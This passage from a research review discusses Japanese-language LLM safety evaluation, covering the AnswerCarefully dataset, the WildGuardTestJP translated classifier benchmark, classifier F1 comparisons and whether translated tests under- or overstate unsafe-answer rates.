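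The main collection of questions written in Japanese is AnswerCarefully. According to *LLM-jp* (2024), the Japanese research collaboration of the same name created it after finding no existing Japanese dataset for safety training or for testing the safety of a model's answers. Members and paid annotators wrote questions and reference answers by hand for each type of risk. The first version, from April 2024, had 945 questions, 762 for development and 183 for testing.

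*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version with 1,800 questions and answers. The risk categories come from earlier English datasets, but the questions are original and reflect how people in Japan use language models. Fine-tuning a Japanese model on the dataset made its answers safer without making its general answers less useful. The researchers also tested 12 Japanese models with the questions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) cites a version of the paper from LREC 2026, a conference on language resources.

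*LLM-jp* rates answers on a five-point scale. A score of 1 means a severe safety violation, and a 2 means a mild or moderate one. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 all mean that the answer is safe, and differ mainly in how helpful it is. An average score could therefore be misleading. A model that gets a 5 on 60% of questions and a 1 on the other 40% averages 3.4, which is higher than the 3.0 of a model that is always safe but gets a 3 on every question. The share of answers that score 1 or 2 is a better measure of risk.

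AnswerCarefully works well for finding failures on questions that matter in Japan. It works less well for measuring an undercount, because its questions have no matching translated English prompts. If a model did worse on AnswerCarefully than on a translated test, the Japanese questions might just be harder. Although the questions are new, the categories could also leave out harms that the English datasets overlooked.

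The later version includes English translations of the questions, which Suzuki and colleagues added to help people build similar datasets for other countries. Testers could also use the translations to ask a model each question in both languages. Since the setting would stay Japanese, a difference in unsafe answers would come from the language or the translation. To measure the effect of the setting, testers would need another version of each question with the Japanese details replaced, as in the Korean and American versions of ROK-FORTRESS.

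### Safety classifiers in Japanese

Developers often use a safety classifier to screen a chatbot's incoming requests and its answers, and testers can use the same kind of model as a judge, as Gaikwad did. A classifier that works poorly in Japanese can weaken the chatbot's protection and distort its measured attack success rate.

Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, in *WildGuardTestJP* (2026), tested classifiers on a Japanese translation of WildGuard's test set. They work at the Japanese company SB Intuitions and presented the paper, which had no peer review, at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. They built the translation in three steps:

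1. A translation model translated each item, criticized its own version and revised it.
2. A second model rated the results and flagged 71 prompts and 111 answers as bad.
3. Three models took turns at retranslating the flagged items, but failed to produce an adequate version of nine prompts and two answers.

Two other models tested as raters accepted nearly every translation, including ones that the chosen rater had correctly flagged. An automatic check can therefore pass a bad translation, and the result depends on which model does the checking.

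Seven people then labelled 200 of the translated items, and Kavumba and colleagues compared these labels with the original English ones. They report Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Kappa reported for the English dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 79.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Does the answer refuse? | 88.0% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
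| Is the answer harmful? | 87.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the translation preserved what people need to label the items consistently. The kappas for the English dataset are similar, which supports this conclusion because it suggests that people also disagree about many of these items in English. But the kappa for harmful answers is only 0.54 despite 87.5% agreement, because most answers are harmless and people would often agree by chance. These figures imply that about 16% of the answers, or 32 of the 200, are harmful.

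The Japanese and English labels differ on 25 answers, which is a lot given that the English labels mark 32 as harmful. If the differences are split evenly between the two directions, the Japanese readers confirmed only about 20 of those 32. If they are all in one direction, using the Japanese labels would raise or lower the rate of harmful answers by 12.5 points. The paper doesn't give the direction, so we can't tell from the labels whether the translated test overstates or understates risk.

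The next table shows how well several classifiers recognized harm in Japanese. An F1 score of 100 means a classifier caught every harmful item and flagged no harmless ones.

| Classifier | Languages | F1 for requests | F1 for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | Mainly English | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Mainly English | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| WildGuard | Mainly English | 77.3 | 67.1 |
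| PolyGuard-Qwen | Multilingual | 88.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | Multilingual | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| Sarashina-wildguardjp-7B | Japanese | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama3-wildguardjp-8B | Japanese | 88.5 | 77.0 |

The classifiers built mainly for English scored 11 to 24 points below the best one on requests. On answers, the gap was 11 to 14 points when Qwen3Guard's looser setting, which scored 78.5, is included. Kavumba and colleagues attribute this to English safety knowledge transferring poorly. But they give no English scores for the same classifiers, so some of the gap could arise because these classifiers are weaker in every language or define harm differently.

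WildGuard and Llama3-wildguardjp-8B are a closer comparison, because the second was trained on a Japanese translation of WildGuard's training data. The Japanese classifier scored 11 points higher on requests and 10 points higher on answers. This is better evidence that English training carried over incompletely, although the two classifiers may start from different base models. The Japanese classifier may also have benefited from a familiar style of translation, because its training and test sets were translated with the same methods.

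A low F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier would understate risk when used as a judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. One judge catches 50 of them and flags no harmless answers, while another catches all 100 but also flags 100 harmless ones. Both have an F1 score of 67, but the first would put the harmful rate at 5% and the second at 20%, when the true rate is 10%. Testers would need the numbers of missed harmful answers and false alarms, separately for Japanese and English.

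A model developed in Japan isn't necessarily a good judge of Japanese answers either. CyberAgent's calm3-22b-chat, a general-purpose Japanese model, had an F1 score of 32.5 for harmful answers, compared with 75.0 for the smaller Qwen3-14B. It was much better at detecting refusals, scoring 83.3.

### How the evidence compares

The table lists the evidence for each kind of undercount separately. The usual test would understate the rate of unsafe answers where the difference is positive and overstate it where the difference is negative.

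| Language | Kind of undercount | Evidence | Size | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | English results in place of Chinese ones | Neuwinger and colleagues, eight models | −0.7 to +11.2 points on WildGuard, −3.0 to +4.5 on HarmBench | Moderate: same requests and judge, but one Chinese reader |
| Chinese | Translated prompts in place of local ones | Neuwinger and colleagues, localized WildGuard prompts | −5.6 to +1.5 points | Weak: the localized prompts cover only some requests |
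| Chinese | Disguises specific to Chinese | Zaghouani and colleagues | Not measured | Prompts by one writer, no model results |
| Chinese | Errors by the judge | Vij and colleagues, Mandarin answers | People and judge disagreed on 10.6% of answers | Weak: does not give the net effect on the rate |
| Japanese | English results in place of Japanese ones | Neuwinger and colleagues, eight models | 0.0 to +12.4 points on WildGuard, −4.1 to +9.5 on HarmBench | Moderate: same requests and judge, but no Japanese reader |
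| Japanese | Translated prompts in place of local ones | Neuwinger and colleagues, localized WildGuard prompts | −4.5 to +3.2 points | Weak: the localized prompts cover only some requests |
| Japanese | Translated prompts in place of local ones | Choi, Lim and Kim, four models | +5.2 to +11.0 points | Weak to moderate: local prompts also more detailed |
| Japanese | Errors by the judge | Vij and colleagues, two models | +10.0 and +4.7 points | Moderate: 400 answers per model, but labelers saw the judge's labels |
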